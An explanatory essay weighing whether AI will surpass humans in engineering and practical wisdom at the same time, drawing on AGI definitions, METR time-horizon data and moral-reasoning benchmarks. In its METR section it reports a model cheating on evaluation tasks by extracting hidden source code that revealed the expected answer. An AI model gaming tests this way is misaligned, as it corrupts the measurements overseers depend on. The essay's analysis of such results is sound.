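# Will the first AGI surpass humans in engineering and in practical wisdom at the same time?

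## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive work, though definitions differ on how broad. This description leaves open the order in which such a system would overtake people at particular skills. In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Knight Lee (2024) conjectured that the first AGI might be very good at engineering but bad at wisdom and strategy, because long-term wisdom is hard to evaluate and evolution did little to make humans good engineers. In a reply to a commenter, Lee made the broader claim that the first AGI will not exceed humans at engineering and wisdom at the exact same time, "unless it's one sudden jump", because there is no very strong reason from first principles why it should. Lee held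 these views loosely and granted that generative AI at the time seemed equally poor at both.

The claim that the dates differ doesn't imply that engineering comes first, since wisdom might. Taken literally, it is also close to trivial, because two events timed finely enough almost never coincide. It is more useful to forecast which comes first and by how much.

For each ability, the forecaster chooses a human baseline, which is the person or group to compare the AI with, such as the median professional, the best expert, or a team. The threshold is the level of performance at which an AI counts as having surpassed that baseline. The crossing date for an ability is the date an AI first passes its threshold, and the interval is the time between the crossing dates for engineering and practical wisdom. The choice of baseline alone can determine which ability crosses first. A forecaster who compares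 an AI's engineering with the median engineer's, and its judgement with that of the wisest statesman in history, has made "engineering first" much more likely before looking at any evidence.

### Engineering ability and practical wisdom

Engineering ability is skill at designing, building and repairing physical things or software to meet a stated specification, such as the load a footbridge must carry or the output a program must return. Practical wisdom is good judgement about what to do in a particular situation, including which aims are worth pursuing and when to stop. For example, it takes practical wisdom to judge whether a town needs a footbridge at all, and whether to abandon a half-built one because the money would do more good elsewhere.

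An engineer's job requires both engineering ability and practical wisdom. Engineers meet specifications, but they also tell clients when a specification is wrong, which takes practical wisdom. An AI could therefore surpass human engineers in engineering ability and still be a poor replacement for them.

Aristotle drew this contrast in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that young men become geometricians and mathematicians, while people think that a young man of practical wisdom cannot be found. His explanation is that action requires knowledge of particulars, which comes from experience, and the young have had little of it. For example, someone who knows that white meat is healthy but not which meats are white will not make anybody well, whereas someone who knows only that chicken is healthy has a better chance.

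The remark about the young concerns geometry, so it supports a gap between mathematics and judgement more directly than one between engineering and judgement. Engineering is closer to what Aristotle called art, the skill of making things, which he lists as a separate state of the soul from scientific knowledge and practical wisdom. The remark is also a report of common opinion about people. An AI has no youth in the relevant sense, and it can draw on a large written record of other people's experience. Lee and the commenter, Seth Herd, went on to argue about how far reading can replace first-hand experience, among other points.

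### Strategy, philosophy and alignment

People often run practical wisdom together with other things, and a forecast about one of them can pass for a forecast about another.

Strategy is skill at reaching given ends. Aristotle lists it alongside shipbuilding, where the end is a vessel, and says the end of strategy is victory. Neither craft determines whether the ship or the war was a good idea. Lee's post treats strategy and wisdom as one quantity. It proposes testing long-term wisdom by letting an agent make a decision, waiting years and checking whether the agent's goals have advanced. An agent with worthless goals could do well on that test. Herd used "wisdom" in another sense, to mean an evolved tendency to avoid things that might get us killed. So a forecast that "wisdom" will lag may be about planning, caution or the choice of aims, and these may not lag together.

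Philosophical competence is the ability to make progress on questions that have no agreed method. Aristotle also distinguishes philosophic wisdom from practical wisdom. *Walking with Aristotle* (Saint-Andre, 2024) describes the task of philosophic wisdom as grasping the nature of what is, and the task of practical wisdom as deliberating about how to act. Philosophic wisdom corresponds only loosely to philosophical competence, but philosophical competence is also distinct from practical wisdom. A good magistrate may have nothing to contribute to the theory of punishment, and an original moral philosopher may be very bad at running a department. Some decisions call for both abilities because they depend on an unsettled question, such as how much weight a council should give the interests of animals when it decides whether to license a farm.

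An aligned AI has the aims its developers intended. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, leaves alignment out of its list of cognitive capabilities and classes it under propensities, which concern what a system will tend to do rather than what it can do. An aligned system would still carry out a foolish plan if its judgement were poor, and a system with the judgement to recognise the plan as foolish might still have aims its developers never wanted. Practical wisdom, as Aristotle described it, involves both capability and propensity because it concerns action. A test of an AI's advice measures how well it judges, but not whether it would follow that judgement when acting on its own.

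The distinction matters for reading what AI companies publish. In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want powerful systems to remain "aligned with human intent", and write that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". This is a proposal about who should decide, not a prediction that AI won't surpass humans in practical wisdom. They call the automation of everything unfulfilling and dangerous, which is a reason to keep that job for people whether or not a machine could do it.

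### Language models and their uneven abilities

Most of the evidence about the two abilities comes from language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. The network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A trained model should give "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. After each prediction during training, a separate program adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable.

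Developers need further training stages to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant or a programmer. In one stage, human workers pick the best of several responses, and their preferences guide more training. Developers commonly do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can also come from an automatic check when the task is verifiable, meaning that its result can be checked quickly and reliably, as with code that must pass tests. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, attributes most of 2025's gains in capability to long runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on models of roughly the same size as before.

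A benchmark is a set of test items for evaluating a particular capability. GSM-8K, a well-known example, has more than eight thousand word problems at elementary-school level. Scores can mislead because the test items may have been in the model's training data, and because the software around the model can matter as much as the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of how efficiently an AI learns new skills in unfamiliar abstract environments, when it ran inside a specialised software layer. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software.

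Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI's abilities relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Karpathy, who used it on 25 July 2024. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but couldn't correctly say whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the image to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and others, who described a "jagged technological frontier" in which AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as hard. Mollick pointed out the earlier use to Karpathy within minutes, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

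People's abilities are uneven too, so jaggedness has to be defined relative to the human pattern. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) count a model as smooth if its peaks and valleys match those of people, even if it is better or worse than people throughout. A perfectly smooth system would therefore pass the median person at engineering and at practical judgement at the same time, so Lee's conjecture is a claim about jaggedness in this pair of abilities. The paper also describes a related case, the "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman capability in a narrow domain but lacks the common sense to operate safely. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but accept that it may be only a stage of development, after which a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself to overcome its deficits.

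### How the definition of AGI settles part of the answer

If AGI means human level in every skill, it arrives when the last skill reaches that level. The first AGI would then be good at both engineering and practical wisdom by definition, and Lee's good engineer with bad judgement would be a system that came before AGI. The strictest sample definition in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Even this definition doesn't specify how much earlier one of the two abilities might reach that level than the other.

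*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the all-skills reading. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and as skilled at cognitive work as an adult with a good education. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains and scores them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people, with a total of 100% signifying AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The skill that holds back AGI on this scale may therefore have little to do with engineering or practical wisdom, neither of which is among the ten domains. The closest abilities to practical wisdom are planning and attributing mental states to others, which are both part of a domain called on-the-spot reasoning. The framework deliberately excludes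 specialised, economically valuable know-how. A system could score 100% without being tested on whether it can design a pump or knows when to drop a bad project.

OpenAI's definition has a different gap. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and practical wisdom may fall outside that "most". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as those requiring emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They add that economic measures may capture such qualities indirectly, for instance through what makes a chief executive successful. These measures may also capture judgement, which employers pay for in managers and advisers. An AGI in OpenAI's sense may therefore lack practical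 wisdom in some areas, but if it lacked it everywhere, it would fail to outperform humans at a good deal of paid work.

*Levels of AGI* defines several levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. It grades a system by performance, measured against adults who have the relevant skill, and by generality, the range of tasks on which the system reaches that performance. A "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert AGI" the 90th, and either may be superhuman on some of them. The levels don't require physical tasks, so they don't cover much of hardware engineering. In the 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues redefine each level as a minimum of general capability that a system may far exceed in some areas.

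Whether AGI must have practical wisdom depends on which skills the floor covers. The 2023 wording, "most cognitive tasks", would let a system qualify even if it were weak in practical wisdom. One passage in the later paper refers to a floor "across all skills", which would not. A forecaster who uses the levels to predict when AGI will arrive has to specify which wording applies before the forecast implies anything about wisdom.

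Some people think the first AGI is already here. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AGI arrived when machines "started to have language". In 2023 he and Peter Norvig made that case for the language models of the time, which *Levels of AGI* placed at its lowest level of AI, "Emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled human. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the first AGI did not surpass skilled people in engineering or practical wisdom, and the answer to the title question tells us nothing useful.

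OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that in the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, noted that a near-perfect score on its benchmark does not prove that a system is AGI. Forecasters can still estimate when AI will surpass humans in engineering and when it will do so in practical wisdom, because neither estimate requires the term AGI.

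### The possible orders

If AI surpasses humans in engineering before practical wisdom, Lee's conjecture is right in substance, whatever people call AGI by then. *Levels of AGI* warned early on that a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning "may be a dangerous combination". The same worry applies to practical wisdom, though it is broader than ethical reasoning.

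AI could also surpass humans in practical wisdom first. The conjecture would then be wrong, but Lee's broader claim that the dates differ would still stand. This order is plausible if the engineering baseline is much harder to beat. For example, engineering might include physical construction and be judged against the best teams, while wisdom is judged by comparing written advice on everyday decisions with a median adult's advice.

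AGI might pass the human baseline in engineering and in practical wisdom within months of each other. Herd's expectation that AGI will outpace people "pretty quickly in all domains" suggests this, though it gives no dates. A forecaster has to state in advance how large a gap still counts as "the same time". Outsiders see AI progress in releases, so if both abilities pass the baseline between one model and its successor, the public record will show a single date even if they passed it months apart inside the laboratory.

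Finally, AI might never surpass humans in one of the two abilities, because development could stop or the ability could stay out of reach. An AI might also surpass humans in practical wisdom without anyone being able to establish it, because there is no test that both sides accept. The evidence would then look the same as if AI had never surpassed them. None of these cases provides an interval to measure, so a hypothetical forecast of "about four years" between the two events is incomplete without the probability that both happen.

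## How to tell whether AI has surpassed human engineers

Whether AI has surpassed human engineers depends on which engineers an assessor compares it with, what tools each side may use, how often the AI has to succeed and at what cost, and whether the work consists of isolated tasks or whole projects. AI surpassed human software engineers in late 2025 or early 2026 by lenient standards, but hasn't yet done so by strict ones. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests what AI models can do.

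### Choosing the threshold

METR pays people to attempt the same tasks as the AI, so its human baseline depends on their skill. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They come to each task without background knowledge, so METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. In a January 2026 piece for METR, one of its researchers accepted that top engineers would be faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites an estimate that the gap between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the particular field could be as much as tenfold. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the sample of people is very small and biased. If those people are slower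 than typical engineers, AI will seem to have surpassed engineers before it has.

The assessor must also decide whether the human may use AI. This is becoming harder to control, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain. METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower between February and June 2025. It began a second experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but came to regard the data as unreliable. The main reason was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI probably stayed away, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. (An agent is a language model with software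 that lets it use tools and act over many steps.)

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot covered only one task and didn't compare either group with unaided engineers. But if the result generalises, engineers with AI become harder to beat with each new model. An AI could then beat an unaided engineer and still lose to an engineer who uses that same AI. Forecasters should therefore state which tools the human has.

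The required reliability depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 50% success rate would be useless for a footbridge, but it may be good enough for a program if tests catch failures at once and an engineer can run the agent again. The METR researcher writes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, points out that METR's human participants also failed at about half of the one-hour tasks. Some lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the way METR paid them gave them a reason to give up early. Their failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often engineers fail in their own jobs.

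An AI that is able to do an engineer's work can still cost more than a human. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure METR has proposed for this comparison, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors put in about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised entry, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, and METR estimated their expenditure horizons at between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR considers its figure for human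 costs very uncertain, but the result suggests that people were still cheaper for all but small improvements to this program.

### How METR's time horizon works

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long the AI can run without help. When AI agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

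METR starts with a set of software tasks, the shortest of which take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. It times people on them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average does. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. METR's analysis of March 2026 gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

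p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the AI's actual passes and failures most probable.

The curve is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, equals β(ln h − ln t). Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds therefore fall by β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

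Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles (both numbers are invented). A 24-hour task is one doubling beyond the horizon, so the log-odds are −0.6 and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 12 hours halved 2.3 times, or about 2.4 hours. The same calculation gives a 95% horizon of about 24 minutes.

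Real curves can be flatter, which widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its log-odds of success therefore fell by about 0.4 with each doubling of task length.

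Forecasters can also convert the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons into a delay. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a forecaster who demands 80% reliability should expect a similar trend with a later crossing date. In the invented example, the horizons are 2.3 doublings apart. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, the 80% horizon will reach 12 hours about ten months after the 50% horizon does. With the flatter curve of Opus 4.5, the delay is about fifteen months. This method becomes guesswork at very high reliability. The METR researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

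Success rates can also vary widely between tasks near a model's 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the last group.

### The measured horizons and why the longest are unreliable

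The first four rows below come from METR's January 2026 update, which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures are probably somewhat high. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports the confidence interval used here for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last row comes from METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

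| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
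| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating marked as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails, and it is running out of tasks that models fail. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In the January set, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest.

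With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. In its March analysis, METR tried counting Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be so flat to account for a few failures on easy tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR concludes that most reasonable changes to the method would lower the recent 50% horizons and many would raise the 80% horizons.

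Laboratories may also be training for the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, argues that progress in 2025 depended on tasks of one to four hours, that METR had only 14 of these, and that a laboratory could target their published topics, perhaps without meaning to. When METR asked about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replied that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also difficult to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, while discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three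 estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

For an engineering threshold, marking cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three options. A specification includes constraints on how to do the work, and a system that copies the answer has not met them. But this scoring probably underestimates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. The measurement problem persisted into November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update for the last quarter of the year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

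### From benchmark tasks to real projects

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Most engineering jobs are messier, because engineers rely on earlier conversations and familiarity with the existing code, and often have to find out what the client wants. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when assessors judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass its tests and still be so badly written that no one would want to maintain it.

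OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of real tasks inside an AI company that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's curve, the hypothetical model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 77% of three-hour tasks and 65% of six-hour tasks. Some of this gap may arise because a researcher who knows the company's code probably achieves more in an hour than METR's contractors do.

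The success of OpenAI's agents also varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. So the agents were weakest at some of the work closest to engineering. Communication is not the same as practical wisdom, but these figures give forecasters reason not to assume that AI is strongest at engineering.

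Naam uses the same kind of company data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that projections based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. The exact multiples deserve little weight because the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and the projections derive a time horizon from a general index of AI capability. METR's own findings on messy tasks show a gap in the same direction. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If he is right, the delay calculated above from METR's doubling time is too short for real projects.

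In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capability. Epoch is a small organisation that mostly does research, so the result is better evidence of a gap between benchmarks and jobs than of how AI compares with engineers in particular.

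Another way to assess whole projects is to count what reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than it had raised software releases. One would expect this if writing code were only one of several steps that limit how fast a team finishes a product. An AI that surpasses people at writing code may still leave them with most of the work of reviewing, integrating and deciding what to release.

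Cost also matters when comparing AI with human engineers. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contributors costs $1,200. The agents' cost is therefore significant compared with an engineer's pay, though this doesn't prove that they are poor value, because they may do more than one person's work in a day.

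### Engineering outside software

The evidence on mechanical, civil, electrical and chip design is much weaker. One recent source is GDPx, a benchmark the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes it as a set of long assignments in simulated workplaces, each with a default limit of eight hours. It covers eleven fields, including semiconductors, hardware and materials. The best model completed 12% of the work overall. Because nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, the best model probably did better than 12% in some other fields, but the overall score doesn't show whether hardware was one of them.

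In its announcement of Fable 5.2, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic claims "promising results on tasks such as designing hardware devices". This is a company's description of its own product, and the passage gives no success rate for hardware design and no comparison with human engineers. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 outperformed other leading models and most systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. But controlling a robot is different from designing one, and this comparison was with other AI systems. A year earlier, AI's physical skill was very poor. The METR researcher put the time horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

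Computers can check some physical engineering, as they can software. A simulation can show whether a circuit meets its timing requirements or whether a beam will bear its load. Other faults appear only during or after construction, when the soil is softer than the survey suggested or a part costs more to make than expected. AI could therefore surpass engineers at design calculations well before it surpasses them at delivering a working bridge. It would help to set separate thresholds for design and delivery. For design, an assessor could give an AI and a group of structural engineers the same site survey, building code and budget, and ask reviewers to judge the designs without knowing who produced them. The AI would cross the threshold when reviewers approved its designs more often than the median engineer's. For delivery, the assessor would have to wait until the bridges were built.

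### Which thresholds AI has crossed

The case that AI has surpassed human engineers is strongest for self-contained software tasks that a program can check. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled contractor, new to the project, four hours. On METR's central estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 passed this threshold in late 2025, even if the March correction reduced its time horizon by the full 20%. A more cautious assessor would wait until the whole confidence interval lay above four hours, as it did for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Completing such tasks half the time counts as surpassing the contractor only because contractors also fail and the agents are faster.

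At 80% reliability, the threshold has to be lower. METR's analysis implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, and Naam reads about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart, so AI has probably crossed a one-hour threshold. No usable measurement exists at 99%. Marcus is right in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't establish reliable performance. That is a reason to withhold judgement about the 99% threshold, but it isn't evidence of how far away that threshold is.

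AI has not surpassed professionals working on their own projects with full context. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and the models that Epoch AI tested fell short of its standard for employees. We have even less reason to think that AI has surpassed the best engineers or a good team on projects that last months, since METR has no tasks of that length. The strictest baseline is an engineer who uses the same AI, whom AI will surpass only when the engineer no longer adds anything. For physical engineering, neither GDPx nor Anthropic's claims establish that AI has surpassed any professional baseline.

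Forecasters who accept the contractor baseline already have a date for when AI surpassed human engineers, so they only need to estimate the date for practical wisdom. They have to estimate both dates if they require AI to complete whole projects, or if they count bridges and chips as part of engineering.

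## How to tell whether AI has surpassed people in practical wisdom

Practical wisdom is harder to test than engineering. An inspector can check whether a footbridge carries its specified load, but the townspeople may still be arguing ten years later about whether the council should have built it. Researchers test an AI's practical wisdom by rating its advice, scoring its reasoning, checking its forecasts against events, or putting it in charge of something and watching what it does. AI surpassed ordinary people on the most lenient of these tests before it surpassed software contractors at their work, but in the summer of 2026 it still fell well short on tests of what agents do with real responsibility.

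### Why practical wisdom is harder to measure

The results of a decision may take years to arrive, and luck affects them. A council that builds a flood wall looks wasteful if the river stays low, although the wall may have been a sensible precaution. To separate judgement from luck, an assessor needs the results of many decisions, and developers will usually have replaced a model long before the results of its long-term decisions are known. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on why AI's abilities may stay uneven, Toner gives business strategy as an example of a task with this problem. The problem makes it hard to train AI for the task as well as to test it.

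Many practical questions also have no answer that all competent people accept. An assessor can use the majority's view instead, but then a system that is wiser than the majority loses marks whenever it disagrees. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models reproduced human judgements only where people largely agreed. The match became much worse as people's disagreement grew, and the models drew on a narrower set of values than people did. That is a defect in a system meant to represent the range of public opinion, but it is weaker evidence of bad judgement, because the majority's view is least reliable as an answer key on contested questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models relied on different moral values from a nationally representative sample of people,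 and that the differences grew as the models became more capable. This is also weaker evidence of bad judgement, because the more capable models may have been worse judges, better ones, or just different.

The people judging an AI's practical wisdom may be less wise than the AI. They may mark down good advice because they don't see why it is good, or prefer advice that is confident and flattering. Experts are better judges, but they also make mistakes. This problem matters less in engineering, because someone who could never have written a program can still run its tests.

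Giving good advice is also different from acting well. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* describes a distinction psychologists draw between general wisdom, which concerns life and people at large, and personal wisdom, which concerns one's own life. People may deal with their own troubles quite differently from how they think about the troubles of others. An AI has no private life, but it faces a similar test when it acts as an agent instead of giving advice.

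### Advice and moral judgement

The simplest test is to show people several answers to a dilemma and ask which is best, and AI does well on it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated the moral reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of a representative sample of Americans, and slightly above an expert ethicist's. In an earlier experiment, people rated GPT-4's moral evaluations as more rational, trustworthy and intelligent than human ones, though they could recognise the AI's answers by their lack of emotional engagement. If people can tell which answers came from the AI, their opinion of AI can affect their ratings.

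Such ratings measure how good the advice seems before anyone has followed it. Good writing raises them, and language models write well. Models can also reach sensible verdicts for poor reasons. In an experiment described in Scientific American, leading models and people judged the reliability of news headlines. Even when their conclusions were similar, the models' justifications relied on patterns in language, while people's relied on external facts, earlier events or experience. An adviser who is right for the wrong reasons may fail in unfamiliar situations, when people most need advice.

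Experts can set a more demanding standard by writing down in advance what a good answer should contain. MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the answer identifies everyone with a stake in the decision. A language model then judged whether each AI's answer met those criteria, and the best models did surprisingly badly.

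In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to list every relevant consideration, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves some of them out. So Zhu and Lazar gave each model the philosophers' task of writing rubrics, for 100 of the dilemmas. The same automated judge then checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics the model's rubrics covered.

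| Model | Score for a free answer | Score for writing a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models also raised considerations that the philosophers had missed. On 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's, across eleven models. They also found that about 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, so flaws in the rubrics explained a large part of the models' apparent shortfall.

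This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter, but the table also shows the limits of the test. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, wrote rubrics almost as complete as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test can't be measuring much of what makes one a better adviser than the other. Their scores differ by more than 17 points on the free answers, which require a model to select and organise considerations. A long list also gets credit for including a point without saying how much it matters. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to help identify which points were unique, even though its own rubrics were in the comparison and came out best, with 741 unique points against the philosophers' 167. They counted a point only if a separate measure of textual similarity agreed, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

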